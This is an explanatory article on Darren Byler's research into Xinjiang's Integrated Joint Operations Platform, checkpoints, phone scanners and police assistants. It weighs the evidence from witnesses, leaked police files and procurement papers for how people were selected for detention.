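# Darren Byler on face recognition, predictive policing and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

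## The policing campaign in Xinjiang and the evidence Byler uses

Darren Byler is an anthropologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who has studied Uyghur life in northwest China since 2011. Much of his writing concerns the policing system that the authorities built in the Xinjiang region from 2016. Police there set up checkpoints with face-recognition cameras, searched people's phones, and fed what they learned into a regional data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The platform sent officers the names of people to investigate. This is a form of predictive policing, the use of data to pick out people or places for police attention before anyone has established a crime. The state interned some of the people named in reeducation camps without trial. Most of the direct evidence about the system describes the years 2017 to 2019.

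### From the 2009 riots to mass detention

The Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region covers a sixth of China's territory, borders eight countries and has about 26 million inhabitants. The Uyghurs, a mostly Sunni Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, numbered 11.6 million in the 2020 census. The region's roughly 1.5 million Kazakhs are also Turkic-speaking Muslims. The Hui are Chinese-speaking Muslims, and some of them can pass for Han, China's majority ethnic group. In 1953 Uyghurs made up more than three quarters of the region's population and Han 7 per cent. Uyghurs now make up about 45 per cent and Han about 42 per cent, according to the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, OHCHR (2022), which attributes the change largely to Han migration that the government encouraged.

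In *From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, Byler (2021) traces the conflict to Han migration. He argues that the search for oil, gas and cotton land brought Han settlers into the Uyghur-majority south from the 1990s, while Uyghurs lost land and faced discrimination when they applied for the new jobs. In July 2009, after violence between Uyghurs and Han at a toy factory in southeast China, Uyghurs protested in Ürümchi, the regional capital. The protests became riots, and rioters attacked mainly Han residents. Byler emphasizes the police violence of those days and the several thousand Uyghurs who, by his account, disappeared in the crackdown that followed.

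The Chinese government reports thousands of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016. Byler disputes that label for many of them. He describes these as protests that turned violent, in which the police mostly killed or injured Uyghur demonstrators. He does not dispute that Uyghur civilians planned and carried out attacks on Han civilians in 2013 and 2014. On 28 October 2013 a Uyghur family drove a vehicle into a crowd of tourists in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. On 1 March 2014 attackers killed dozens of travellers at the railway station in Kunming, in southwest China. Later that year attackers used cars and explosives at a market in Ürümchi.

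In May 2014 the authorities responded with a campaign that they called the "People's War on Terror" and also "Strike Hard". It targeted more than the people who had carried out attacks or helped them. From December 2014 local officials handed out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which included a big beard on a young man and a sudden decision to give up drinking and smoking. OHCHR observes that Chinese law uses the term "extremism" without the qualifier "violent" found in UN texts, so ordinary religious practice can fall under it. The timing made this worse for Uyghurs, because smartphones had reached the region only a few years before and many people had used the messaging app WeChat to discuss the Quran when the state could not yet monitor speech in Uyghur. The police later acquired tools to search those conversations, which were still on record.

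In *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* (2019), Byler examines a 2016 article by two police academics, Ji Yantao and Yin Wei, who supplied a theory for the campaign and used the word "prevention" 58 times in twelve pages. They wanted police to seize high-risk people pre-emptively, control suspects against whom there was too little evidence, and gather intelligence on the whole population to stop extremist thought from spreading. Byler traces this approach to American counterinsurgency doctrine, Israeli practice and European programmes against radicalisation. He uses the term "pre-criminal" for the kind of person such policing creates, someone whose conduct breaks no law but is treated as a sign of future extremism.

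At first the police detained mainly religious teachers and community leaders. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016 and told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Mass transfers to the camps began around April 2017. The regional government did not amend its regulations to authorise such centres until October 2018, so OHCHR concludes that the detentions had no apparent legal basis for about eighteen months.

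### How the IJOP became known

Human Rights Watch published the first public account of the platform in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. The report drew on procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016, official and state-media reports, and interviews with people who had lived under the system. The supplier named in the notices is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 the parent corporation had announced a government contract for a program to collate citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism from it. "Integrated joint operations" is a term from Chinese military doctrine.

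Human Rights Watch described the IJOP as a system that gathers records about individuals and "pushes" names to police and local officials, who were supposed to act on them the same day. The records came from cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers, and files the state already held on health, banking, vehicles and family planning. Officials who visited people at home added what they saw. Two interviewees said they had watched the computer interface generate lists of people for the police to round up.

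How the IJOP selected people remained mostly unclear. The clearest example in the 2018 account involves an unnamed "big data platform" in one county of Kashgar Prefecture, which may not have been the IJOP. A police researcher explained that if someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit, check what it was for, and lower the alert level if they found nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch learned more when it reverse-engineered the IJOP's phone app in 2019. The 2018 account had already established that the IJOP existed and who built it. It also linked the IJOP to detention, but on thinner evidence from a few witnesses, two work reports by village teams and one official WeChat post.

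### How many people the state detained

Nobody has published a reliable total of the people sent to the camps. When the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asked China for figures in 2018, the government replied that it could give none because people were "continuously coming and going". Human Rights Watch wrote in February 2018 that tens of thousands of people had been sent to the camps since about April 2016. By that September the UN committee was citing estimates from tens of thousands to over a million. In a 2019 essay, Byler gave a figure of as many as 1.5 million but did not show how he reached it.

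Some researchers worked from leaked or official lists for particular places. According to OHCHR's summary, they found that between 10 and 20 per cent of adults from the minority groups in the counties and townships studied were in some form of detention at some point in 2017 and 2018. For one county, Konasheher, leaked police spreadsheets cover almost the whole population, about 286,000 people, and yield a rate of a little over 12 per cent for 2018. Local rates like this are better evidence than a regional total, because a researcher who uses them to estimate the total has to assume that the counties with surviving lists resemble the rest.

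The estimates also differ in what they count. Some cover only the camps, while others add detention centres, where police hold and interrogate people before deciding what to do with them, and some include prisons as well. In one Ürümchi district in February 2018, the police recorded 803 people in reeducation and about 787 in detention centres, so including detention centres nearly doubles the count there. Length of stay also affects the figures. The former detainees OHCHR interviewed had generally spent between two and eighteen months in a camp, so more people must have passed through the camps than were inside on any one day.

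Prison sentences are a separate count that partly overlaps with the others. Courts in Xinjiang sentenced 8,136 people to five years or more in 2016 and 86,655 in 2017, according to official statistics that OHCHR collected. In an October 2021 conversation with ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Byler put the number of criminal prosecutions from roughly 2017 to 2020 at 533,000. He added that not all of the accused were necessarily Muslims or connected with the camps.

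### The Chinese government's account and the UN assessment

The government first denied that the camps existed as critics described them, then from 2018 defended them as "vocational education and training centres". In its 2019 white papers it described them as schools that taught Chinese, law and job skills to people who had committed minor offences or been influenced by extremism. Officials said trainees could join or leave at any time. The government also reported that since 2014 it had broken up 1,588 terrorist gangs and arrested 12,995 terrorists, and that no terrorist incident had occurred in Xinjiang since 2016. In December 2019 the chairman of the regional government announced that all the trainees had "graduated", and the government has since maintained that the centres are closed.

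OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. Its staff had studied laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked documents, and had interviewed 40 people in depth, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region. None of the interviewees had been able to leave a centre or go home for a visit. OHCHR concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place at least from 2017 to 2019 and that it "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It was even more cautious about the surveillance system, writing of documents that "appear to detail" it. China's mission to the UN responded that the report rested on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", as the South China Morning Post reported in *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

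OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed. It found signs that the state had moved from internment to imprisonment, including a detention site at Dabancheng, near Ürümchi, that grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020. Byler reached a similar view in 2021, based on reporting by an Associated Press journalist who had gone inside that site and found former camp cells in use as jail cells. In 2026 the campaign coalition End Uyghur Forced Labour complained, in *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists*, of a "lack of substantive follow-up" to the UN assessment.

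### Byler's research and its limits

Byler first went to Xinjiang in 2003, as an undergraduate interested in photography, and has lived in the region for two years in all. He did most of his fieldwork in Ürümchi in 2014 and 2015, among young Uyghur men who had moved to the city from the countryside. He explained on the university podcast Below the Radar, in the episode *Terror Capitalism and Uyghur Dispossession*, that this research is the main basis of his book *Terror Capitalism: Uyghur Dispossession and Masculinity in a Chinese City* (2022). Few writers on the camps share his knowledge of how people lived before the mass detentions. The police had not begun using the IJOP at the time of this fieldwork, so it cannot show how the system worked.

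When Byler returned in 2018, he could no longer contact most of the men he had known. Many were in camps, so he studied the checkpoints instead. He travelled by bus because migrants did and because police checked buses more closely than planes. In Kashgar that April, he was held for nearly an hour by a police assistant, one of the low-ranking contract workers who staff the checkpoints. He watched young Uyghurs queue to hand over their identity cards and phones, but could not quite tell which scanning app the assistants were using. An observer at a checkpoint can see who has to stop and what they must hand over, but not the rules inside the software.

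In 2020 Byler interviewed about 40 people in Kazakhstan, most of whom had recently crossed the border. Around 15 had been detainees, and their stories make up most of *In the Camps: China's High-Tech Penal Colony* (2021), which also draws on people who worked in the camps. Byler gives some of them pseudonyms to protect them and their relatives, so other researchers cannot easily check those accounts. People who reached Kazakhstan are also unlikely to be typical of everyone the police detained. Such witnesses are still the best source on conditions in the cells, and OHCHR heard much the same from its own interviewees. They can say less about how the data system worked, and several told Byler that they still did not know why the police had taken them.

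The Ürümchi police files, an internal police database of about 52 gigabytes and close to 250 million rows, fill part of that gap. Reporters obtained the database and described it in The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021). Byler analysed documents from it for the article and for his own books. The database includes weekly police reports, minutes of neighbourhood security meetings and records of checkpoint stops, so it shows what officers reported to their superiors as they worked. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) later drew on the same database independently. OHCHR judged a number of leaked Xinjiang documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

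The files have clear limits. They centre on one city, where Uyghurs are about 12 per cent of the population, whereas in the rural south they have made up more than 90 per cent. Byler said on the news programme Democracy Now! that the documents date from 2017 to 2019. Some code in the database refers to material missing from the leak, such as call recordings and location data, and The Intercept could not establish how much of it the police collected. Officers also had reasons to make their weekly numbers look large.

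Alongside the files, Byler uses procurement papers, which come from the state and cover the whole region. They record what an agency ordered and what it wanted the equipment to do, but not whether the equipment worked as advertised or was ever used. Human Rights Watch needed other reports and witnesses to establish that the IJOP was in regular use in Kashgar.

From these materials Byler developed the idea of "terror capitalism", an economy in which the state treats a whole people as potential terrorists and so makes it possible to profit from them. Technology companies gain contracts and a vast supply of faces, voices and phone records to use in developing their products. Factories gain workers who cannot refuse a job without risking being sent to a camp. Byler estimates that the state put $7.2 billion into the region's information security industry in 2016 and 2017. In Franceschini and Byler's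 *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism* (2021), the interviewer suggested that the idea might play down the responsibility of the Chinese authorities. Byler replied that he did not deny the Party's role but thought that a focus on its leaders hid the economic causes. The term is an interpretation of the system's causes, so a reader can reject it and still accept his description of a checkpoint.

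Newer evidence is hard to get. The regional authorities had stopped publishing sentencing data by 2019, and OHCHR found little relevant official information on the camps from after that year. Adrian Zenz, who has studied Xinjiang mainly through government documents, writes in ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) that surveillance has made traditional fieldwork there impossible and that China's data security laws now treat routine research inside the country as potential espionage.

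## How checkpoints, phone scans and the IJOP select a person

Byler describes selection as a loop. The police first record a person's face, fingerprints, blood type and DNA, and machines at checkpoints later compare people with those records and with a watchlist. Phone searches add to these records. When the IJOP sends an alert, local police question the person and rate how far the state can trust them. The person may then go free, remain confined to a neighbourhood or be sent to a detention centre. Officers enter the outcome in the database, where it affects the next check. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

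### The arrest of "Alim"

*Ghost World* (2019) gives the fullest single case, that of a Uyghur man in his twenties whom Byler calls Alim. In mid-2017 he came home from studying abroad, and police pulled him off the plane on a nationwide warrant. They told him that his trip put him under suspicion of being "unsafe". They then gave him a "health check", in which they took his DNA, blood type and fingerprints, recorded his voice and scanned his face. Byler cites a government count that 18.8 million of the region's 21.8 million people went through such checks. The authorities presented the programme, "Physicals for All", as a public health measure, but The Intercept found in the Ürümchi police files that the work routinely went through police posts and that people who failed to submit their data faced fines.

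The police took Alim from the airport to a detention centre. They interrogated him for hours, deprived him of food and sleep, and kept him in a cell with twenty other men. He got out after two weeks because a relative intervened. Soon afterwards he went to meet a friend for lunch at a mall. He scanned his identity card and stood in front of a camera at the entrance, and an alarm sounded. The guards let him in, but within minutes officers from the local convenience police station took him into custody. The police had built thousands of these small street-corner posts across the region. Alim learned that he was on an IJOP blacklist. The officers advised him to "just stay at home". If he tried to enter a hospital, bank, park or shopping centre, or to leave his own police precinct, the system would alert the police again.

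The police had a warrant for Alim before he reached the mall because he had travelled abroad. The machine at the mall only matched him with a list he was already on. Byler writes that the system had "predicted that he was a potential terrorist", but there is no evidence of prediction in this case, only that Alim had gone abroad and then spent time in detention. It is also unclear whether his face or his identity card set off the alarm, since he had presented both.

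Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) quotes a former detainee, also under the pseudonym Alim, who tells a nearly identical story about a mall. He is probably the same man, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence. The second version adds that he could go everywhere for the first week after his release. When he asked the police what had changed, they told him, "They update the list every day." Another alarm went off at a checkpoint on his way back from a water park, because he had left his city without permission.

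### Faces, identity cards and phones at the checkpoint

*Totalizing Infrastructures* (Byler, 2021) describes a checkpoint that Byler went through in 2018 in Turpan, an oasis city with a Uyghur majority. Two of its three lanes had turnstiles, scanners for faces and identity cards, metal detectors and "data doors", which matched the SIM card in a person's phone to the person's identity card. The third was a plain metal gate, where a Uyghur police assistant looked at the people in line and let through those who appeared to be Han without asking for their cards. Byler had only a foreign passport, so an officer registered him by hand and scanned his face with her smartphone. While he waited, a young Uyghur man whose card had set off an alarm came in, his hands shaking, and tried to explain what had triggered it.

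Human Rights Watch found that the data doors also read phones' hardware identifiers without people's knowledge, so the IJOP can track a phone from one checkpoint to the next.

The open lane helps to explain how rules that do not mention ethnicity could still affect mainly Uyghurs, since people who walk past the scanner cannot set off its alarm. Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang and that most of the behaviour it flagged had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. But some of the police software did explicitly use ethnicity. The Intercept found that the Ürümchi database had a search marker for Uyghurs, which grouped them with terrorists and ex-convicts, and no marker for Han.

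The Intercept also published a screen from a police phone app showing the result of a face scan, with five possible matches from police records. The first has a rating of 95.58 per cent. That entry labels the man a subject of "backflow prevention", a programme meant to keep extremist ideas from entering from abroad, and includes an instruction to arrest him at once if he is the right person and otherwise to collect information. The officer has to decide whether the man standing there is one of the five candidates. Human Rights Watch found similar instructions in the code of the IJOP's own app. When a checkpoint matches a person, an officer may have to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest.

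Several companies claimed that software could do what the assistant at Turpan did by eye. Hikvision, a camera maker that won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the IJOP, advertised tools that would recognise Uyghur faces automatically. In December 2020 the surveillance-industry publication IPVM reported that two other Chinese companies, Megvii and Huawei, had worked together on a "Uighur alarm" for video monitoring. Megvii denied doing business in Xinjiang apart from selling face-recognition systems for hotel registration. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, an archive at the University of British Columbia, lists a 2017 paper from Xinjiang University on a new face database and its ability to distinguish the region's ethnic groups. Police at Turpan in 2018 evidently did not need such software. The advertisements and research are good evidence that companies and researchers wanted to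 automate the recognition of ethnicity, but they do not establish that police at a particular checkpoint relied on it.

### What the phone scanners search

Police also searched phones, at checkpoints and on the street, with scanners they called "counterterrorism swords". Meiya Pico, a Chinese maker of digital forensics tools, built some of them. Byler explains in *The Xinjiang Data Police* that a police assistant connected the phone to the scanner, which took less than two minutes to compare the phone's contents with as many as 53,000 audio, video, picture and text files that the authorities had linked to religious extremism or terrorism. If the scanner found a match, it sounded an alarm and set the file aside for closer examination. It also searched WeChat, email and other messages, and copied contacts and images of faces into a police database.

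This kind of search finds files that are already on a list. It cannot establish who downloaded a file or why. Baimurat, a former police assistant, said the police detained a cousin over a second-hand phone that someone had once used to download a video of a Uyghur protest. The cousin had no way of knowing about the download.

The scanners supposedly detected banned apps such as WhatsApp or Twitter 90 per cent of the time, even after the owner had deleted them. Byler mentions no test behind that figure, which covers only apps and doesn't measure how well the devices found religious files, let alone terrorists. Each unit cost between $2,000 and $3,000. Qitai County, where Baimurat worked, spent at least $65,000 on them in 2017, enough for roughly 20 to 30 devices.

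According to police files, the 40 convenience police stations in Qidaowan, an Ürümchi neighbourhood of around 30,000 people, searched 2,057 phones and ran face recognition on 935 people in one week of April 2018. The stations reported "No suspects" that week but sent in 237 intelligence reports. The police fed the phone data into the IJOP. Residents were already complaining in 2017 that their phones had been searched at checkpoints three times in a night. Some went back to older phones to avoid the searches, but the IJOP counted giving up a smartphone as suspicious.

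### Inside the IJOP app

Human Rights Watch learned about such signs from a copy of the app that police and officials use to communicate with the IJOP. It obtained the copy, a version dated 20 November 2017, in early 2018 and engaged Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers rebuilt some of the app's screens and read the source code for others, and a person who knew the app recognised the results. Because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they could see what officers were meant to do with the app, but not any real person's file or the central system's calculations.

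The forms in the app have fields for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, car colour, bank account and relatives. The app's code lists 36 "person types" for officers to watch. Some are plainly connected with religion or the state's campaign, such as unofficial imams, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and anyone who had been through political education. Others include households that use an abnormal amount of electricity, people who seldom use the front door, and families with more children than the rules allow. Officers also had to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, mostly foreign messaging apps and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people in China use to reach blocked websites.

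The app assigns officers what it calls investigative missions. In one type, the IJOP detects unusual electricity use and sends an officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation work, a farming household, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further, and reports back. Other missions begin when the system loses track of a phone, identity card or vehicle, or when the person who buys petrol for a car is not its registered owner. The system could compare buyers with owners because drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe their identity cards at petrol stations since July 2016. Officers also had to question people whose relatives had gone abroad or merely acquired a new phone number.

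Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to run on "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who does not own the car. This fits Byler's account of how an alert reaches the local police. The alert starts the inquiry, and the officer who receives it has to judge whether the person's answer is good enough.

A 2018 report in the Ürümchi police files describes one such order, in which the IJOP sent police to investigate a WeChat group for travellers. A relative of an alleged extremist had received an offer of free travel in the group. It had more than 200 members from Muslim minorities, many of them related to people in custody. The investigation led police to one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he had "good behavior" and that they did not suspect him, but they still confiscated his phone, arranged for officials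 to keep watch on his household and entered a record about him in the system. By The Intercept's reading, the real reason was that his eldest sister had taken part in an online religious discussion group five months earlier.

### Interviews and ratings

Police also collected information in person. In 2017, according to Byler, neighbourhood officers set out to interview the region's more than 14 million Muslim residents and rate them on ten criteria. Three were being Uyghur, being of military age and being underemployed, so a young Uyghur man without steady work met all three regardless of what he had done. Three more were regular prayer, unauthorised religious knowledge and having taught children about Islam at home. The other four were foreign ties: holding a passport, having travelled to any of 26 Muslim-majority countries, having overstayed a visa and having an immediate relative abroad.

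The officers then rated each person safe, average or unsafe. In other texts Byler translates the levels as trustworthy, normal and untrustworthy. He does not explain how many criteria made a person unsafe, or whether officers counted them. Other sources also indicate that such sorting took place. The Intercept found a three-level rating with the same names in the police files, and the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Chinese Sources* collection includes data-collection forms that categorised people by employment, religion and age.

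People rated unsafe went to detention centres, where interrogators pressed them to confess and to name others. A person rated safe could lose that rating at any time if a detainee named them. The state also sent 1.1 million civilians to stay with Uyghur families for a week at a time. These visitors offered food without saying whether the meat was halal, and gave children sweets to get them to talk about their parents.

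In *The Xinjiang Data Police*, Byler also writes that people lost points from a "trustworthiness" score for leaving their permitted area, driving someone else's car or failing to carry a smartphone. He gives no source for the points. Similar infractions appear in the IJOP app, but there they lead to an investigation, and the scores that Human Rights Watch found in the app measure how well officials carry out their tasks. A points system for residents may have existed in the central system or on paper. The three-level rating is much better documented and does not depend on a points system.

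### Vera Zhou and the yellow square

A rating or a detention continued to affect people after their release. Vera Zhou, a Hui student at the University of Washington, where Byler had taught, came home in 2017 to see her boyfriend. The police detained her because she had used a VPN to reach her university email. They held her for several months in a cell with 11 other women, then released her on condition that she stay in Kuytun, her home town in northern Xinjiang. Byler told her story, using her real name, in *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, which ChinaFile published in December 2020.

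Zhou is almost certainly the "Anni" of an essay Byler had published that January. Each is described as a Hui student who came home from the American West Coast to see a boyfriend, used a VPN for her university email and shared a cell with 11 women. Each also had a father who warned her that she was now "one of 'those' people". The dates differ slightly, since Anni got permission to leave in October and Zhou landed in Seattle on 18 September 2019, but Byler may have altered details in the earlier essay to protect her.

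After her release, Zhou got around by passing as Han. At checkpoints she claimed to have forgotten her identity card and wrote down a false number, or she walked through the lane that Han people used. Byler (2020) recounts in *Do Coercive Reeducation Technologies Actually Work?* that in mid-2019 an officer tapped her on the shoulder in the street and led her into a convenience police station. On a monitor she saw her face inside a yellow square, while the other pedestrians had green squares. A text box beside her face identified her as Hui and as a "converted" former detainee. She realised that the police were using the face scan they had taken just before she entered the camp.

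This is stronger evidence for face recognition than Alim's case because the camera identified her without an identity card, but it still rests on one witness. In the ChinaFile version, the alarm goes off at a mall after she scans her card. This may be a separate incident or another account of the same one. In both accounts, the authorities let her off with a warning. Byler thinks the yellow square meant the system had again classed her as a pre-criminal, though the label on the screen recorded only what the state had already done to her.

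In early 2017, police in southern Xinjiang began testing a system that linked security cameras to a database of listed people and tracked their movements within a set area, according to Radio Free Asia's *Authorities Testing Facial-Recognition Systems in Uyghur Dominated Xinjiang Region*. The report relied on a source of Bloomberg's, and Radio Free Asia could not immediately confirm the details. Byler found a 2017 feasibility study for a camera system in Shawan, a mostly Han county near Kuytun. The study called for 4,791 networked cameras, 70 of them with face recognition, at places such as mosques and stations. The software was to compare a face with up to 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds, although the whole county had only about 200,000 inhabitants.

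The study also provided for technicians to manually set the comparison threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software reports a match. A lower threshold produces more alarms, including more false ones. In December 2017 the county police awarded the construction contract for 105 million renminbi. From later notices and state media, Byler concludes that the police bought and used significant parts of the system, though not necessarily all of it. For instance, the study had called for 77 convenience police stations, and the county built 42 in 2017.

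### Fixed rules and "learning"

In *Ghost World* Byler writes that the IJOP is "always learning", and says of his own trip through the checkpoints, "I, too, was training the IJOP." In the technical sense, a program learns when it uses examples to adjust how it classifies things. Most of the evidence about the IJOP shows only that more information was added. Officers entered names, faces and interview notes in a database, and the police lengthened their lists of suspicious WeChat groups. The Shawan system was supposed to add new pictures of residents to its image library as it ran. Such a system catches more people as it grows, even if it classifies them the same way as before.

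The face-matching software certainly used machine learning. It is not known whether machine learning also helped choose whom to suspect, because Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, but there was interest in using it that way. In 2017 the state company that built the IJOP opened a laboratory in Ürümchi with the Xinjiang police to fund research on big data and security risks, and researchers connected with both wrote about using electricity consumption patterns to predict whether someone was a threat.

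By 2021 Byler was making the point more carefully. He told The Intercept that the system was "beginning to automate in some ways, especially around face surveillance", and cited the 935 face scans in Qidaowan and the growing number of IJOP orders in documents from 2018 and 2019. These figures are good evidence that the police were scanning more faces and receiving more instructions from the platform, but fixed rules and a longer watchlist could have produced both increases.

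## How far the system depends on human labour

Companies that sold equipment in Xinjiang described software that could watch and pick out people by itself. Leon Technology, a Chinese security company, said its cameras worked with an AI system that flagged suspicious behaviour "on the scale of seconds". At a trade fair in Ürümchi in 2017, its spokesperson spoke of 10,000 video access points in the countryside around Kashgar and added, "This many images will 'bind' many people." Much press coverage describes the role of software in similar terms. According to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025), American technologies made the mass detentions possible by "targeting, tracking and grading virtually the entire native Uyghur population".

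The best argument that the system depends on technology is its scale. No workforce could compare every passer-by with a watchlist of thousands of faces, or search phones as fast as the scanners did. Software also makes some of the most important decisions, because the IJOP chooses the names it sends to officers. Even Byler wrote in 2019 that automated detection of Islamic activity online had led to the detention of hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs.

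Byler came to emphasise the workers who collect the data, run the checks and act on the alerts. In *Ghost World* (2019) he wrote that the government hoped the IJOP would run "with ever less human guidance" and free security staff for work in the camps. He also wrote that the police had hired over 100,000 new officers to introduce the technology. By 2021 he had read the Ürümchi police files, and he listed the reliance on low-level police among his main findings. He wrote that the systems "cannot simply be plugged in and work their magic on their own". This is compatible with the 2019 essay, which described what officials wanted, because the later finding concerns what police were doing in 2018 and 2019. In the July 2023 slides *AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, Byler wrote that the system needed an army of coerced workers "for now", which leaves open that a later system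 might need fewer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, drew a similar conclusion in 2019 from Human Rights Watch's study of the IJOP app, because officials had to enter so much of the data by hand.

### Baimurat's work as a police assistant

Byler's main witness to this work is Baimurat, the former assistant whose cousin the police detained over a second-hand phone. Baimurat is a Kazakh with a degree from Xinjiang Normal University. He had come back from Kazakhstan to find medical care for his child and could not get steady work. Around December 2016 he saw an advertisement for assistant police in Qitai County. The job paid him nearly 6,000 yuan a month, about three times the minimum wage. After several weeks of training that felt to him like preparation for a war, he went to work in a convenience police station.

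At first he watched monitors. Each station had screens showing dozens of camera views, and the assistants could turn some of the cameras with a joystick and zoom in on faces. Other cameras pointed at the assistants so staff in a central command post could check that they were looking. "If we stopped looking, we would be punished," he told Byler.

Around the middle of 2017, the assistants received phone scanners and began stopping people in the street. They could stop any car and ask everyone in it for phones and identity cards. Baimurat and his colleagues understood that they should target Muslims. The scans showed whether a person had worn a veil, installed WhatsApp or travelled to Kazakhstan, and the assistants reported anything suspicious to their superiors.

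He then learned that the people he was catching were being sent to a middle school in the town, which the authorities had turned into a camp with an electric fence and watchtowers. One day his superiors sent him to help move nearly 600 detainees there from the county jail. He shackled their hands and feet and put black hoods over their heads. An old woman with an injured leg could not walk, and the assistants dragged her to the bus.

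Software helped with the scanning, but not with stopping cars or shackling prisoners. Baimurat's account is also good evidence that one worker did all these jobs in turn, so police who automated the monitors would still have needed him for the rest.

### From data janitors to data police

Byler calls these workers "data police", adapting a term from the scholar Lilly Irani. She used "data janitors" for the low-paid contractors who train software to recognise objects, behaviour and people by doing small tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Companies present the software as automatic, although it relies on these contractors' labour. Byler sees the same arrangement in Xinjiang, where assistants supplied the faces, contacts and phone files that the police systems depended on.

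The comparison with janitors fits collecting data better than training software, since Baimurat describes gathering material and passing it upwards but doesn't mention correcting the software's results. Unlike janitors, the assistants could also stop the people whose data they took and hand them over for detention.

Baimurat's superiors told the assistants that they could not quit, and the assistants feared being sent to a camp themselves if they failed to show "no mercy". When one assistant gave a Uyghur detainee a cigarette in view of the cameras, an officer took the assistant away and his colleagues never saw him again. Baimurat escaped only because he held Kazakhstani citizenship. In mid-2018 he went secretly to Kazakhstan's visa office in Ürümchi, which issued him a travel document. Human Rights Watch likewise found that failing to carry out the campaign could be dangerous for officials,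 particularly those from ethnic minorities. Byler holds that better conditions, or even the right to resign, would not be enough to give the data police justice, because they were helping to build a system that could detain them and their relatives.

### Neighbourhood workers and home visitors

Besides police assistants, the workforce included staff from the neighbourhood offices that Chinese cities have long had. These staff work for the civil affairs ministry, not the police. Under "grid management", the authorities divide a city into small zones and make such staff responsible for units of 100 to 1,000 households. A former Xinjiang officer told Byler that these workers used to help people in need, but that after the violence of 2009 their job became much like police work. They found out where residents lived and worked, whether they had money troubles and whether they were satisfied with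 the government. They reported this to the local police station, which passed it up to the district and the city.

In 2018, neighbourhood workers in Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of Ürümchi, had a watchlist of 810 detainees' relatives, whose homes they had to enter every day. They looked through belongings for signs of religion, checked that a monitoring app was on each phone, and made sure the relatives attended flag-raising ceremonies. Cameras could have recorded attendance at the ceremonies, but they could hardly have replaced the workers who searched the homes.

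The 1.1 million civil servants who stayed with Uyghur families outnumbered the police many times over. They pressed their hosts to drink, smoke and dance, and looked for resentment in families that had lost someone to the police. Their observations probably gave the IJOP its most detailed information about private opinion, though most of the visitors were not security workers.

### How many police the state hired

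Byler gives two totals for new police, over 90,000 and over 100,000. The smaller one goes back to *Chen Quanguo* (2017), a Jamestown Foundation paper for which Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted job advertisements. They found 90,866 security-related posts advertised in Xinjiang between August 2016 and July 2017, 95 per cent of them for assistant police. Byler writes that the police hired about this many people, but not all the advertised posts were filled. In the 21 recruitment rounds for which Zenz and Leibold could compare advertisements with hires, the police filled about 70 per cent of assistant posts. At that rate, they would have hired around 60,000 assistants in the year.

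Byler's 2023 slides list 60,000 "grid workers" alongside about 30,000 regular police. The grid workers are probably police assistants, since he lists civil affairs staff separately. He gives no source for the figure of over 100,000 in *Ghost World*. It could cover a longer period. Xinjiang had also advertised nearly 40,000 police posts between 2009 and July 2016, which brings the total since the Ürümchi riots to roughly 130,000.

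By any of these counts, the region was unusually heavily policed. *Policing East Turkistan*, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), cites a conservative estimate of 478 police and other security posts per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. Pay, which averaged 4,700 yuan a month for assistant posts that year, helps to explain how the state found so many recruits. These posts usually required only a middle or high school education, so they appealed to rural Uyghurs with few other prospects.

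### What the Ürümchi police files show

Byler gives his fullest evidence in *Chinese Infrastructures of Population Management on the New Silk Road*, his chapter in Denmark and Myers's *2020–21 Wilson China Fellowship* (Wilson Center, 2021). The chapter draws on about 40,000 of the Ürümchi police files. Most are short reports from 2018 and 2019 on encounters between police assistants and people the police had flagged. Each gives the time, place and reason for the encounter and the person's ethnicity, so Byler could map where the checks took place and whom they affected. He also read the longer weekly reports from police precincts.

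Byler found that about 80 per cent of policing fell on Uyghurs and other Muslims, who made up less than 20 per cent of the city's population. A chart in the chapter puts the share at more than 84 per cent of reports. Only 16 per cent of reports dealt exclusively with Han, who were 71 per cent of the population. These figures are shares of reports, so they don't measure police time or how many people were stopped. The city's police leaders had also told staff to leave out matters unrelated to terrorism or minorities, so the files may make police work look more one-sided than it was. The instruction is also strong evidence that the leaders wanted police to focus on terrorism and minorities.

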